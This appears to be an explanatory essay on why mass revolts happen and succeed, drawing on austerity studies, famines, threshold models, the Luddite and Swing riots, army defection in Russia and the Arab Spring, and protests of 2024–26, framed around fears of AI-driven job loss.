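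In Europe, where many people depend on public services and benefits, government budget cuts can also cause hardship. *Austerity and anarchy* (Ponticelli and Voth, 2020) compares government spending with unrest in 24 European countries from 1919 to 2008. It counts riots, demonstrations, general strikes, political assassinations and attempted revolutions reported in the New York Times. The average country had fewer than 1.4 incidents in a year when spending rose, 2.7 when the government cut spending by more than 3% of national income, and about 4 when it cut 5% or more. Tax rises had little effect on unrest.

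Recessions could explain this pattern, since they force governments to cut spending and also anger people in other ways. Ponticelli and Voth addressed this by using the past budgets of neighbouring countries. Governments tend to copy their neighbours' policies, so cuts predicted from those budgets should depend less on conditions at home. The predicted cuts also led to more unrest, although a regional slump could still distort the estimate.

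Budget cuts had a much larger effect than recession. For a country of 10 million people with an economy shrinking by 2%, raising cuts from 1% to 10% of national income increased the predicted number of incidents from 0.1 to 1 a year. With cuts kept at 1%, a 10% fall in the economy increased it only to 0.27. This may be because people know who decided on a budget cut and think protest might reverse it, which fits Smith and Huo's conclusion about how people explain a gap.

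The extra incidents were mostly demonstrations, riots and general strikes, not attempts to seize power. They occurred only in democracies, where protest is safer. This difference is uncertain, because Ponticelli and Voth found in an earlier version of their paper that autocracies and democracies responded in much the same way, and because foreign newspapers may miss protests that a dictatorship hides.

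### Famines without revolution

These studies cover losses that leave most people able to march, strike or fight. Famine is far more severe, but three of the worst famines in modern history did not lead to revolution. If desperation were enough to cause revolution, famine should be among its most reliable causes.

In Ireland, blight began to destroy the potato crop in 1845. Of some 8.5 million people, about a million died and at least another million emigrated. Hungry crowds attacked food carts and shops in 1846 and early 1847, but riots became rarer as the famine went on. In July 1848 the nationalist William Smith O'Brien tried to start a rebellion in Tipperary. He could not feed his recruits and would not let them seize food from its owners, so most went home, and the rising ended in a skirmish with police at a farmhouse. The poor lacked the food to sustain a rebellion. They also lacked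 a united movement to lead it, because the main nationalist organisation had split in 1846. Emigration also took away many of those who still had some money and strength.

At least two million people died in the Bengal famine of 1943. The economist Amartya Sen blamed the famine mainly on wartime inflation, which pushed the price of rice far above what rural labourers could pay, rather than on a shortage of rice. The colonial government supplied cheap food to workers in Calcutta's essential industries, so the people best placed to strike could eat. It had also jailed the leaders of the Congress party after the Quit India protests of 1942. Starving villagers walked to Calcutta to beg, and many died there within sight of food shops. They had no leaders, and the city did not depend on their labour, so they could not force the government to act by striking.

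China's famine of 1959–61 killed tens of millions of people, after the government had forced farmers into communes and taken too much of their grain. Some villagers raided granaries, but no uprising came close to threatening the government. Communal canteens controlled the food, so local officials could starve anyone who caused trouble. Villagers had no independent organisations, and because militias stopped them from leaving and officials intercepted letters, they had no reliable way to learn that people elsewhere were starving too. China was also a fairly equal country by then, so the famine is evidence about the effects of misery rather than inequality.

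These three cases can't show that famine makes revolution less likely, since they are famous partly because no revolution followed. They do show that extreme desperation is not enough to cause one. In Ethiopia, a famine in 1973 helped bring down the emperor, Haile Selassie, the following year. The starving peasants did not overthrow him, but their hunger gave people who were not starving another reason to revolt. Students publicised the famine, taxi drivers went on strike over fuel prices, and soldiers mutinied over their pay and conditions.

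### Why discontent stays private

Even well-fed and angry people have a reason not to join a revolt. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that members of a large group often free-ride, meaning that they won't work for a shared goal because each will benefit whether or not they help. Gordon Tullock, another economist, applied the argument to revolution in 1971.

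Let B be what a person gains if the revolt wins, and p the amount by which that person's joining raises its chance of winning. Let C be the expected cost of joining and R any private reward that only participants receive. A self-interested person joins if:

p × B + R > C

Suppose victory is worth 1,000 coins to each poor person, and one more participant raises the chance of victory by 1 in 100,000. The first term is 0.01 coins. If joining carries a 1% chance of a prison sentence as bad as losing 500 coins, C is 5 coins, so the person stays at home unless R is nearly 5 coins. If inequality grows until victory is worth 2,000 coins, the first term rises to 0.02 coins, and the person still stays at home. A wider gap can therefore make revolution far more valuable to the poor as a group while barely changing any one person's decision.

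Tullock concluded that people mostly join revolutions for private rewards, such as loot or a job in the new government. His account fits paid recruits in armed groups better than unpaid crowds. Many people protest out of duty, anger or loyalty to their friends, and villages and unions can shame those who stay away. Joining also becomes less risky as a crowd grows, because the police can't arrest everyone. Free-riding, or leaving others to take the risks, therefore makes revolt harder but doesn't prove that it is irrational.

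Fear also hinders revolt by hiding how many people are discontented. People publicly support a government they privately dislike, which the economist Timur Kuran calls preference falsification. Each person who pretends makes the government look more popular to everyone else, so most of a country can want change while each person thinks few others do. Kuran cites a survey that asked East Germans, a few months after the 1989 revolution, whether they had expected it a year earlier. Only 5% said they had, and 76% said it had taken them completely by surprise.

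### One rioter or a hundred

In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter showed how much can depend on one person in a crowd. In his model, each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must already be rioting before that person joins in. Imagine 100 people in a square, one with each threshold from 0 to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, and the person with threshold 1 joins in. Those two rioters are enough for the person with threshold 2, and the process continues until all 100 are rioting.

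Now suppose that the person with threshold 1 has a threshold of 2 instead, and everyone else is the same. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, but nobody joins, because everyone else needs to see at least two people rioting first. A newspaper might describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as decent citizens who watched one vandal, even though the crowds' average thresholds are nearly identical, at 49.50 and 49.51.

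The even spacing of the thresholds makes this example unusually fragile, but Granovetter found a similar jump with a more natural pattern. Suppose the thresholds of 100 people follow a bell curve with an average of 25. If the standard deviation is 12.2, the riot stops at about six people, but if it is 12.3, nearly everyone joins. The average threshold is the same in both cases, but the second crowd has slightly more people with very low thresholds, enough to set off the rest.

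A forecaster therefore can't use even accurate measures of poverty and anger to predict whether a particular country is about to revolt. The forecaster would also need to know how thresholds vary across the population, especially among the few people who would act first, and who can see whom. People living under a harsh government hide this information, and many don't know what they would do. Comparisons across many countries can still show that falling incomes or rising food prices increase the risk, because differences between crowds partly average out.

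A quiet country may therefore be one person away from an uprising, so calm is poor evidence that people are content. But a country can also stay quiet for decades if the government finds the people with the lowest thresholds and arrests or frightens them. Hanauer's claim that revolt is inevitable would follow from the model only if people's thresholds kept changing at random and the government did nothing to raise them.

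## What happened when machines took people's work?

A labour-saving machine can make its owner richer while the people it replaces lose their wages. This is closer to what people fear from AI than droughts and falling crop prices, which leave a whole region poorer. English workers attacked such machines in two large waves, the Luddite campaign of 1811–16 and the Captain Swing riots of 1830–32.

### The Luddites

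The Luddites were textile workers who named themselves after a mythical leader, Ned Ludd. According to The National Archives' *Record revealed*, their attacks began in Nottinghamshire in 1811 and spread the next year, mainly to Yorkshire and Lancashire. The Nottinghamshire men knitted stockings at home on frames rented from their employers. High rents kept once prosperous knitters poor, as *Luddites Destroy Woolen Machines* describes, and employers were selling cheaper, worse-made stockings. The Luddites petitioned and wrote to officials, but they also smashed about a thousand machines between March 1811 and February 1812, by The Victorian Web's estimate. The frames were in cottages across many villages, so a small group could break one and disappear.

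In early 1812 Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death. The government also sent troops, about 12,000 according to Macmillan's *The English Luddites and Machine Breaking* and 14,000 according to Klein on History.com. Wellington had far more men than that fighting Napoleon in Spain by 1812, although popular histories often say he had fewer. The comparison works at best for the smaller force he took to Portugal in 1808. Klein says that two dozen Luddites were hanged. The Macmillan textbook's figure of 60 to 70 looks much too high, since the two largest groups of executions, at York and Lancaster, account for 25.

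The main wave of attacks was over by December 1812, partly because of the troops and partly because trade improved, according to the reference publisher EBSCO. Scattered attacks continued until 1816. The House of Lords rejected a bill to regulate the stocking trade, and employers kept mechanising.

### Captain Swing

The Swing riots were larger, and the rioters were farm labourers. Labourers spent much of the winter threshing, beating grain from its husks by hand with a flail. This work provided up to half of their winter income. A Canterbury landowner recalled that threshing had kept at least fifteen men in his parish employed until May.

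Andrew Meikle invented a threshing machine in 1786, and farmers bought more of them after 1810 as prices fell and the machines became reliable. A horse-powered machine made each worker about five times as productive, and a water-powered one about ten times. Horses, women and boys replaced the men who had threshed with flails. *Rage Against the Machines* (Voth and Caprettini, 2017), a working paper on the riots, uses unemployment figures from 1834 to estimate the effect on employment. Rural unemployment was on average 5.5 percentage points higher in winter than in summer, and the gap was 2.1 points wider where threshing machines had spread.

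The first riots broke out in Kent in August 1830, after bad weather and a poor harvest. *The Interaction of Structural Factors and Diffusion in Social Unrest* (Aidt and Leon-Ablan, 2021) counts nearly 3,000 incidents by the following spring. Labourers burned barns and hayricks, broke threshing machines, demanded money and chased out the officials who ran poor relief. Farmers received threatening letters from a fictitious "Captain Swing". One letter writer in Surrey told a farmer to raise the men's pay, let them keep a pig and get rid of his "hay devil".

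The labourers mostly wanted higher wages and more work. They also wanted lower rents and tithes (payments to the Church), and according to The Peel Web, farmers supported them on both. In some areas they broke no machines. In *Swing, Swing Redivivus, or Something After Swing?*, Griffin (2009) says that the protests in much of Surrey and east Sussex were about wages and poor relief. The labourers were not demanding the land itself, so even complete success would not have been a social revolution.

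### Did the machines cause the riots?

Historians had long blamed threshing machines, but bad harvests and tighter poor relief were also plausible causes. In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) tried to isolate the effect of the machines.

Nobody had kept a register of threshing machines, so Caprettini and Voth searched 118,758 issues of 60 regional newspapers for advertisements that mentioned one. Some advertisements were for farms that came with a machine, and others were from manufacturers listing their customers. Caprettini and Voth added machines named in surveys of English farming, for a total of about 600 machines across 9,674 parishes. Riots occurred in 26.1% of the parishes with a recorded machine and 13.6% of those without.

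That comparison could mislead in either direction. Farmers who expected trouble may have decided against buying a machine, which would hide part of the effect. Parishes with machines may also have differed in other ways that led to riots. In addition, most machines did not appear in the newspapers. Rioters attacked threshers in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those parishes had appeared in an advertisement.

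Caprettini and Voth used soil as an instrument for the adoption of machines, as other researchers have used rainfall. Early machines were profitable only for wheat. Most British clay soils held water and were hard to work, so farmers grew more of their wheat on lighter ground. A parish with a lot of heavy clay should therefore have had fewer machines, for a reason unrelated to how angry its labourers were.

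A parish with only heavy soil had 0.034 fewer recorded machines and 0.218 fewer riots than a parish with none, after allowing for population density, distance from the first riot and several other factors. Dividing 0.218 by 0.034 gives about 6.4 extra riots per machine.

The estimate of 6.4 riots per recorded machine is too high to take literally. Each recorded machine stands for several that the newspapers missed, so the effect of one real machine must have been much smaller. Even then, 600 recorded machines at 6.4 riots each would account for 3,840 riots, more than took place. The margin of error runs from about 3 to 9.5 riots per machine. The working paper also suggests that the estimate mostly reflects major wheat-growing parishes, where losing winter work hurt most. The evidence that machines caused a good deal of the unrest is much stronger than the evidence for any particular number.

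The method also assumes that soil affected riots only through the machines. Caprettini and Voth found that heavy soil was unrelated to poor relief, the share of people working in agriculture, or the amount of rioting before 1830. According to the working paper, the result would lose statistical significance only if some other effect of soil explained about three-quarters of the link. It is still hard to rule out that soil also affected the riots through hunger, because the 1830 harvest was poor and may have hurt wheat parishes more than others.

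The effect of the machines also depended on whether labourers had other ways to support themselves. The link between machines and riots was a third as strong in the half of parishes closest to a manufacturing town as in the other half. Caprettini and Voth think labourers near a town could leave for other work instead of rioting. The link was stronger where landowners had enclosed more of the common land, taking it into private use. Labourers had often grazed a cow or a few sheep there, and without it they depended almost entirely on wages. These comparisons don't use the soil method, so Caprettini and Voth call them suggestive.

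Machines explain only part of where the riots happened. Aidt and Leon-Ablan found that riots also spread between neighbouring parishes, and that this spread more than tripled the direct effect of local conditions. Riots spread more easily to parishes with likely leaders, but leaders didn't seem to start unrest on their own. This fits Granovetter's model, in which many people join only after seeing others take the risk.

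### What the labourers won and lost

Local magistrates responded slowly at first. A new government took over in November 1830, and by December the authorities had arrested more than 2,000 people. *Captain Swing*, an encyclopedia entry, reports that courts nationwide heard 1,976 cases and sentenced 252 people to death, of whom 19 were executed, nearly all for arson. The courts sentenced another 505 to transportation, or exile to the Australian colonies, and 481 of them sailed. Beckett's *Swing riots* adds that more than 700 people went to prison.

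The riots brought concessions. Many farmers agreed to a minimum wage, and many put their machines away, sometimes on their landlord's orders. Landowners also began renting out far more allotments, small plots where labourers could grow food. In January 1831 a group of poor men from Herne marched to Canterbury to complain about their relief. The magistrates ordered the parish to pay them 13s 6d a week, although its officers said they couldn't afford it.

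Wage gains were harder to keep. Griffin reports that within weeks of the trials, farmers in several Sussex parishes were cutting pay again. At Billingshurst they agreed to pay married men 10 shillings a week and single men 6. Labourers responded with strikes and arson, and in July 1831 a group destroyed a threshing machine on a Kent farm that machine-breakers had visited the previous October. Griffin found nearly eleven times as many arson attacks in south-east England in 1831 as the standard history had counted, so the trials did not simply crush the movement. But he found only one more threshing machine destroyed in the region in 1832 and 1833 combined.

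The riots may have slowed mechanisation for longer. Caprettini and Voth's working paper compares parishes within 35 kilometres of an attack on a threshing machine. Those at an average distance from a riot later acquired 42% more labour-saving farm machinery than those where riots had occurred. In a wider sample, parishes at the average distance of 32 kilometres had a third more inventors with patents in the following decade than riot parishes. The published article omits both findings. The comparison has no equivalent of the soil method, so riot areas may have fallen behind for other reasons. The inventor result also excludes parishes near the manufacturing centres, where about three-quarters of patents originated.

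If the slowdown was real, the violence protected some winter jobs for years. That helped the labourers, but it preserved their old wages and gave them no share of the wealth the machines produced.

The New Poor Law of 1834 was a much larger setback. Before it, the English poor had a legal right to subsistence, and about a tenth of the population received relief (Clark and Page 2000, *Is There Profit in Reforming the Poor?*). Under the new law, officials were supposed to help able-bodied people only if they entered a workhouse, where conditions were deliberately harsh. Relief payments fell sharply. Local property taxes had paid for relief, so the cuts reversed redistribution by leaving more money with property owners and less with the poor.

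The riots may have helped the case for the cuts. An official report blamed the unrest partly on the "demoralisation" of labourers whose parishes topped up their wages, though The Peel Web says the commissioners already wanted a new law. Economists including Malthus had attacked poor relief for decades, so Parliament might well have cut it anyway. The reformers expected employers to raise wages once the subsidies ended, but according to The Victorian Web, that didn't happen until the 1850s.

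The labourers therefore gained something, but little of it lasted. Some earned more for a season, some kept their threshing work and some got an allotment. By the mid-1830s they had a weaker safety net, and the same people still owned the land. The riots may also have helped to pass the Reform Act of 1832, but that law did not give farm labourers the vote.

### Robots and votes

More recently, workers who lost out to machines have also been able to respond by voting. In *Political Machinery* (2018), Frey, Berger and Chen compared American local labour markets in the 2016 presidential election and found that support for Donald Trump had risen more where industry had adopted more robots. They estimated that Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin would have voted for Hillary Clinton if robot use had not grown in the years before the election. Trump won each of those states by less than one percentage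 point, so even a small effect could have changed the result.

Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021) studied individual voters in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015. They estimated each voter's exposure to robots from the jobs that person would probably have held before robots spread, how easily machines could do those jobs, and how quickly the country was adopting robots. They didn't rely on current jobs because someone who has lost a factory job may now drive a van. People with greater exposure were more likely to vote for the radical right.

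Neither study counted riots, so they can't show that voting replaced violence. But nothing like the Swing riots accompanied the spread of industrial robots in these countries, where displaced workers had the vote and unemployment benefits. English farm labourers had neither in 1830. Many radical-right parties campaign mainly on immigration and national identity, not redistribution. Both studies cover industrial robots before generative AI, and job losses across office work could produce a different reaction.

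Swing was also unusual because the machines affected so many people at once. Voth said in the American Economic Association's *Kill the machines* (2020) that most job losses since the Industrial Revolution have hit a few per cent of the workforce at a time, as when automatic dialling replaced telephone operators. Threshing had kept much of the farm workforce busy for months each year. Automation that quickly affected a large share of workers might therefore cause more unrest than robots have so far.

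Even in 1830, though, the machines had taken only part of the labourers' work. Farmers still needed them to bring in the harvest, and Voth and Caprettini think the return of farm work in spring 1831 did much to calm the protests. Farmers' need for labour also gave the labourers bargaining power. That summer, striking labourers at Bridge in Kent seized and broke a farmer's scythes, which cut wheat with fewer workers than sickles did. The farmer, who needed people to cut his crop, came to terms with them. In a fully automated economy, an owner would not need the strikers back, and they could not move to a factory town for work.

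## What decides whether a mass revolt wins?

The Swing riots spread across much of southern England but never came close to bringing down the government. The state had money, the landowners who ran the country wanted order, and the soldiers obeyed. Scholars who compare successful and failed revolts usually find that the successful ones faced a government that had lost at least one of these supports. War or debt had crippled the state, the elite had split, or the troops would not fire.

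### States that run out of money

Skocpol argued that peasants in France, Russia and China had rebelled many times without success, and won only when the state was already failing. In her account, a monarchy competing with stronger rivals needs more money for its army, so it tries to tax or reform its landowners. If they are powerful enough to refuse, the government can no longer put down rural revolts.

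France before 1789 fits this account well. It had borrowed heavily to fight Britain in the American War of Independence, and by 1788 about half of government spending went to debt payments. Nobles and law courts blocked new taxes, so the king had to summon the Estates General, an assembly that had not met since 1614. When peasants attacked manor houses in the summer of 1789, the government had no money and couldn't trust its regiments.

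But the Latin American wars that Geddes examined show that a state weakened by war can survive. Rebels still need someone to organise them before they can take advantage of a state's weakness.

### Elites that fall out

The sociologist Jack Goldstone added the elite to this explanation. When the number of educated or wealthy people grows faster than the number of good positions, some of them lose out. They have money, connections and experience of giving orders, and now a reason to side with an angry crowd. Goldstone used this idea to explain the English Civil War and the French Revolution.

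Peter Turchin, who began his career as an ecologist, turned Goldstone's theory into a forecasting tool. Turchin and Korotayev (2020), in *The 2010 structural-demographic forecast for the 2010–2020 decade*, set out the index, which multiplies three quantities:

Political stress = mass discontent × elite competition × state fiscal distress

Each quantity has its own formula:

- Mass discontent = (1 ÷ relative wage) × share of people living in cities × share of people aged 20 to 29
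- Elite competition = (1 ÷ relative elite income) × (number of elite members ÷ number of government jobs)
- State fiscal distress = (national debt ÷ GDP) × share of people who distrust the government

The relative wage is a typical worker's wage divided by GDP per person, so it falls when GDP per person grows faster than wages. Relative elite income is a typical elite income divided by GDP per person.

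The index multiplies its parts, so a value near zero in one keeps the total low. Suppose, using invented scores from 0 to 10, that country A scores 9 for worker anger, 9 for conflict among elites, and only 0.5 for government debt and distrust. Its total is 9 × 9 × 0.5 = 40.5. Country B scores 4 on each part, for a total of 64. Adding the parts instead would make A look much more dangerous than B, at 18.5 against 12.

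In this model, if the elite doubles in size while wages and government jobs stay the same, the elite competition part of the index quadruples, because each member's average income halves and twice as many people compete for each post. The elite grows whenever the relative wage is below a certain level, because cheap labour leaves more income for owners and lets more people join the elite. Low relative wages therefore raise the index twice, first by making workers poorer and then by overcrowding the elite. The gap between workers and owners has a large effect on the index, but it can't produce a high score in a country with a solvent and trusted government.

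In 2010 Turchin forecast that instability would grow over the next decade in the United States and western Europe. Unrest had been falling for decades, so he was not simply extending a trend. According to Time, his model showed American turmoil becoming severe around 2020. When Turchin and Korotayev checked the forecast against data up to 2018, they found that riots and anti-government demonstrations had risen roughly tenfold in the United States after 2010, and that Britain followed the same pattern. The huge protests over the police killing of George Floyd also fit the forecast, as did the attack on the US Capitol, though both came after the data ended.

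Turchin and Korotayev's check can't show that the index predicts when a government will fall, because it measured protest, most of it legal. They counted any peaceful demonstration of at least 100 people, and after 2010 these outnumbered American riots by five to one, whereas riots had dominated the unrest of the late 1960s. They left out revolutions and major government crises because these are too rare in rich democracies to analyse.

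Unrest also rose in France, Italy and Spain, for which nobody had yet built a full version of the model. The same forces may have been at work there, but the 2008 financial crisis and the budget cuts that followed could also explain the rise in all five countries. Turchin and Korotayev acknowledge that the index leaves out shocks from abroad.

Many historians distrust the method. The theory's long waves last two or three centuries, so the United States has had time for only about one, which is very little to test a cycle on. Turchin also describes a shorter cycle in which violence peaks about every 50 years, but the peak due around 1820 never came, which he attributes to favourable conditions. A cycle can fit almost any history if good conditions can cancel a peak and bad ones can cause violence between peaks. Debt divided by GDP is also a rough measure of fiscal distress. Japan still pays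 its police, even though its public debt has been about twice its GDP or more for over a decade.

### Soldiers who will not fire

Even a bankrupt government with a divided elite can survive if its soldiers are willing to shoot. In *Armies and the Art of Revolution* (1943), the British writer Katharine Chorley argued that rebels can't defeat a modern army if the government uses it at full strength, and that armies usually become unreliable after losing a war. In a 1974 study, the sociologist Diana Russell compared rebellions in fifteen countries and scored how disloyal the armed forces were in each. She found no case in which rebels won while the military stayed loyal.

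Bellin, in *Reconsidering the Robustness of Authoritarianism in the Middle East*, explains how generals decide whether to shoot protesters. They want to keep order but also to protect the army's unity, reputation and income. Shooting a few armed men does the army little harm. Shooting thousands of peaceful people can turn the public against it, and conscripts who see their neighbours in the crowd may refuse the order or desert. Shooting is therefore riskier for the army when the crowd is larger.

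Whether an army shoots at protesters also depends on what would happen to its officers if the ruler fell. Some armies promote on merit and have an identity separate from the government, so a general can imagine keeping his job under a new ruler. In others, the officers are the ruler's relatives, business partners or fellow sect members, so they expect to fall with him and have much more reason to shoot.

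Defection, the refusal of soldiers, police or officials to carry out a ruler's orders, depends partly on what senior officers and officials choose to do and partly on the risk that their subordinates will refuse orders. A general may hold his men back because he doubts they would obey.

### Russia in 1905 and 1917

Russia had two mass revolts in twelve years under Tsar Nicholas II. Both came during an unsuccessful war, but only the second overthrew him.

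In January 1905, during a war with Japan, troops in St Petersburg fired on workers marching to the palace with a petition. Strikes spread, and in October a general strike stopped the railways. Tsar Nicholas II promised civil liberties and an elected parliament, which satisfied some liberals and split the opposition.

Most Russian soldiers in 1905 were peasant conscripts, paid so little that their regiments hired them out to earn money. In the last months of that year they mutinied around 200 times, mostly over the conditions of their service. The government raised their pay and improved their rations in December, and many units that had mutinied were soon putting down peasant revolts. Also in December, the Semyonovsky Guards, an elite regiment, crushed an armed uprising in Moscow with artillery. Russia had made peace with Japan in September, and a very large foreign loan in spring 1906 rescued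 the state's finances.

By February 1917 the First World War had killed many of the experienced guardsmen. The capital, now called Petrograd, had a garrison of well over 100,000 men, largely new recruits, older reservists and soldiers recovering from wounds. They lived in packed barracks and expected to go to the front. The state paid them partly with newly printed money, and prices had risen to several times their 1914 level.

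Bread shortages and strikes brought crowds into the streets, and on 26 February, by the calendar Russia then used, some units obeyed an order to fire and killed dozens of people. Overnight, soldiers of the Volynsky regiment who had taken part in the shooting decided not to fire on the crowds again. In the morning they killed an officer and went to neighbouring barracks to persuade others to join them. Tens of thousands of soldiers had changed sides by nightfall.

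The elite then split as well. Leading members of parliament formed a new government, and the army's senior commanders advised Nicholas to abdicate, hoping that Russia would fight better without him. He gave up the throne on 2 March, four days after the troops had fired on the crowds.

Russian peasants and workers were poor and angry in both 1905 and 1917. In 1905 the government still had reliable regiments and foreign lenders, and it used concessions to divide its opponents. In 1917 it had little left to offer, and the soldiers nearest the palace were the most afraid of being sent to the front.

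### Four armies in 2011

The Arab Spring allows a comparison between countries because large crowds challenged several long-standing rulers within a few months. Barany (2011), in *The Role of the Military*, points out that all the rulers who fell had ordered their forces to suppress the protests, with lethal force if needed, although many observers later thought they had been too squeamish to use force. The armies' responses varied from country to country.

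| Country | Who the soldiers were | Who paid them | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tunisia | A small army with many conscripts, kept out of politics | The state, on a modest budget | Stood between the security forces and the crowds |
| Egypt | A large conscript army drawn from all of society | The state, the army's own businesses and the United States | Held back from firing on the crowds, then pushed the president out |
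| Bahrain | Sunni Muslims, some hired abroad, in a mostly Shia country | The monarchy, generously | Crushed the protests |
| Syria | Mostly Sunni troops under mainly Alawite officers | The state, which also allowed the army some business activity | Used tanks and heavy weapons on protesters |

Tunisia's president, Zine al-Abidine Ben Ali, relied on his police, who outnumbered the 35,000 soldiers by about four to one and received much more money. The army gained little from his rule. When the police lost control, Ben Ali turned to the army chief, Rachid Ammar. By Barany's account, Ammar rejected an order to support the police and placed his soldiers between them and the protesters. Other scholars doubt the story of a dramatic refusal and say the army mostly stood aside. Ben Ali fled in January 2011, four weeks after the protests began.

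Egypt's army had much more to lose. It ran factories, farms and tourist businesses, and received $1.3 billion a year in American aid. Some units detained and abused protesters in the first weeks. But the generals disliked President Hosni Mubarak's apparent plan to hand power to his son Gamal, a businessman, and they could not be sure that conscripts would fire on the crowds. They concluded that the army could do without Mubarak, and he resigned on 11 February. The army kept its businesses, which had given the generals a reason to protect the system but had not made them loyal to Mubarak personally.

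Bahrain's rulers chose not to conscript Shia citizens, to keep them from getting weapons and training. The protesters were overwhelmingly Shia, so Sunni soldiers could see them as outsiders and possible allies of Iran. About 1,000 Saudi troops and 500 police from the United Arab Emirates also arrived to support the monarchy. The protesters lost even though more than 3.5% of the population took part, a level at which, according to a popular rule of thumb, no campaign fails.

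In Syria, President Bashar al-Assad and most senior officers came from the Alawite minority. Many officers also had reason to fear revenge, because the army had killed thousands of people in Hama in 1982. Bellin notes that Assad relied on wholly Alawite units for much of the shooting, since ordinary Sunni soldiers might refuse. Some conscripts and junior officers did leave. According to an analysis published by the Belfer Center, subordinates are most likely to obey when their commanders can watch and punish them closely.

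Assad survived for another thirteen years with military help from Iran and Russia. In late 2024 his allies were busy elsewhere and his soldiers were badly paid and exhausted. When rebels advanced from the north-west, much of the army went home. Assad raised career soldiers' pay by half on 4 December, but he fled the country four days later.

In Libya and Yemen, the armies split. Barany reports that Muammar Gaddafi had kept Libya's regular army short of resources and favoured units under his relatives. He tried to keep the rest loyal by offering cash, making threats and taking commanders' families hostage. Almost all the units in the east defected, and NATO bombing helped the rebels win the war that followed.

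Hardship explains these differences poorly. Bellin argues that if the depth of grievances had decided where the wave began, Tunisia would have been the least likely starting place.

Conscription doesn't fully explain which revolts win either. The successful uprisings in Serbia, Georgia, Ukraine, Lebanon and Kyrgyzstan between 2000 and 2005 all faced conscript armies, while the failed protests in Burma in 2007 and Zimbabwe in 2008 faced professional soldiers. But Russia's conscripts saved the tsar in 1905, and Syria's conscript army held together well enough in 2011 to keep Assad in power.

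Explaining a revolt's success by the army's defection risks circular reasoning. Soldiers often abandon a ruler because they see he is losing, so defection may be a result of defeat as well as a cause. Shama (2019), in *To Shoot or to Defect?*, argues that scholars often overlook how armies judge a ruler's ability to survive the crisis. To forecast whether a revolt will win, one must know beforehand what the soldiers will do. Officers' sect, pay and prospects are visible in advance and were good clues in Tunisia and Bahrain, but Bellin admits that Egypt could have gone either way.

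### Peaceful and armed campaigns

*The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (Chenoweth 2020) measures how often revolts succeed, using 628 mass campaigns between 1900 and 2019 that tried to remove a national government, expel an occupier or win independence. It updates the count behind *Why Civil Resistance Works*, a 2011 book Chenoweth wrote with the political scientist Maria Stephan. A campaign counts as a success if it achieved its goal within a year of its peak.

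Of the 565 campaigns that had ended, 51% of the nonviolent ones and 26% of the violent ones succeeded. Another 16% of the nonviolent and 12% of the violent campaigns had limited success, and the rest failed. Chenoweth attributes the gap mainly to the larger size of nonviolent campaigns. They can attract older people, parents and others who would never join a guerrilla army, and a broad crowd is more likely to include somebody a soldier or an official knows. Police in Serbia refused orders to shoot at demonstrators in 2000. Economic elites can also defect. In South Africa, strikes, boycotts and foreign sanctions led many white business owners to support the end of apartheid.

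The comparison does not prove that any particular rebels would do better without weapons. People may take up arms because the government has already crushed peaceful protest, as in Syria, and armed campaigns would then face the harshest opponents from the start. Chenoweth says that unarmed campaigns keep their advantage after allowing for the type of government, its repression and its military strength, but no statistic fully measures how willing a ruler is to kill. The data also leave out movements that the police broke up before they grew large, so the 51% success rate is much higher than the chance that an angry population will overthrow its rulers.

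Success has also become rarer. In the 1990s, 65% of nonviolent campaigns succeeded, but since 2010 less than 34% of nonviolent campaigns and 8% of violent ones have. These figures stop in 2019, so they exclude the wave of the mid-2020s.

One explanation is that governments have learned to infiltrate movements, provoke them into violence, and use digital tools to find and arrest activists. Chenoweth accepts that this happens but puts more weight on changes in the movements. At its peak, the average campaign involved 2.7% of the population in the 1990s but only 1.3% after 2010. Protesters now rely heavily on marches arranged through social media, which are quick to set up but less disruptive than a long strike and often have no organisation behind them. Violent fringes, which give governments an excuse for repression, also became more common, rising from about a third of nonviolent movements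 to more than half.

These explanations are hard to separate because skilful repression could itself keep crowds small. Social media may also have lowered the average success rate by making it easier to start campaigns with little chance of winning. It is less clear whether greater brutality contributed. Peace Science Digest, summarising Chenoweth's work, reports that 92% of nonviolent campaigns faced lethal force after 2007, compared with 80% before, but that mass killings of nonviolent protesters had become less common.

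### The protests of 2024–26

Most protesters don't try to bring down their government. The Carnegie Endowment's *Global Protest Tracker* recorded more than 107 significant antigovernment protests in over 57 countries in the twelve months to September 2026. According to NDTV, protesters sought regime change in only seven countries, or about 12%. Some of those attempts failed, as in Georgia, where large protests over a disputed election did not remove the ruling party.

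Protesters' aims can grow once the state starts shooting. Bangladesh's uprising began in the summer of 2024 over quotas that reserved government jobs for certain groups. According to *Who inherits the Gen Z uprisings?* (Dhar, 2026), the state killed an estimated 1,400 people, and the prime minister, Sheikh Hasina, fled in a military helicopter five weeks after the protests began. The police did much of the killing, but the night before she fled, army commanders decided that their troops would not fire on civilians to enforce a curfew.

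Bangladesh's soldiers are volunteers, and many earn extra money on United Nations peacekeeping missions. The UN's human rights chief later said his office had warned the army it could lose this work if it joined the repression, although the army said it knew of no such message. Nobel Peace Prize winner Muhammad Yunus led an interim government. The Indian Express reports that Tarique Rahman of the Bangladesh Nationalist Party, one of the country's two old political machines, became prime minister after the February 2026 election. The students' party did badly.

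Nepal's government fell faster. In September 2025 it blocked dozens of social media platforms, where young people had been mocking the luxurious lives of politicians' children. Police fired on the protests that followed, and more than 70 people died in the unrest. Prime Minister K. P. Sharma Oli resigned within two days. The army took control of the streets and oversaw talks on a successor, while protesters debated candidates on the chat platform Discord (Geo News, 2026). A youth-backed party won the next election by a landslide and made Balendra Shah, a 35-year-old rapper, prime minister. Protests also helped bring down leaders in Bangladesh, Madagascar and Peru, but Nepal is the only one of the four where a party the protesters backed went on to win power.

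Soldiers who decide a revolt can also take power themselves, as happened in Madagascar. Power cuts and water shortages set off protests there in September 2025. CAPSAT, an army unit that had helped bring President Andry Rajoelina to power in 2009, refused to fire and joined the crowds, and Rajoelina left on a French military aircraft. The unit's colonel now runs the country and, according to Dhar, has arrested leaders of the protest movement.

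In Peru, protests over crime and corruption weakened President Dina Boluarte, but it was Congress that removed her, in October 2025. Four months later, it removed her successor too.

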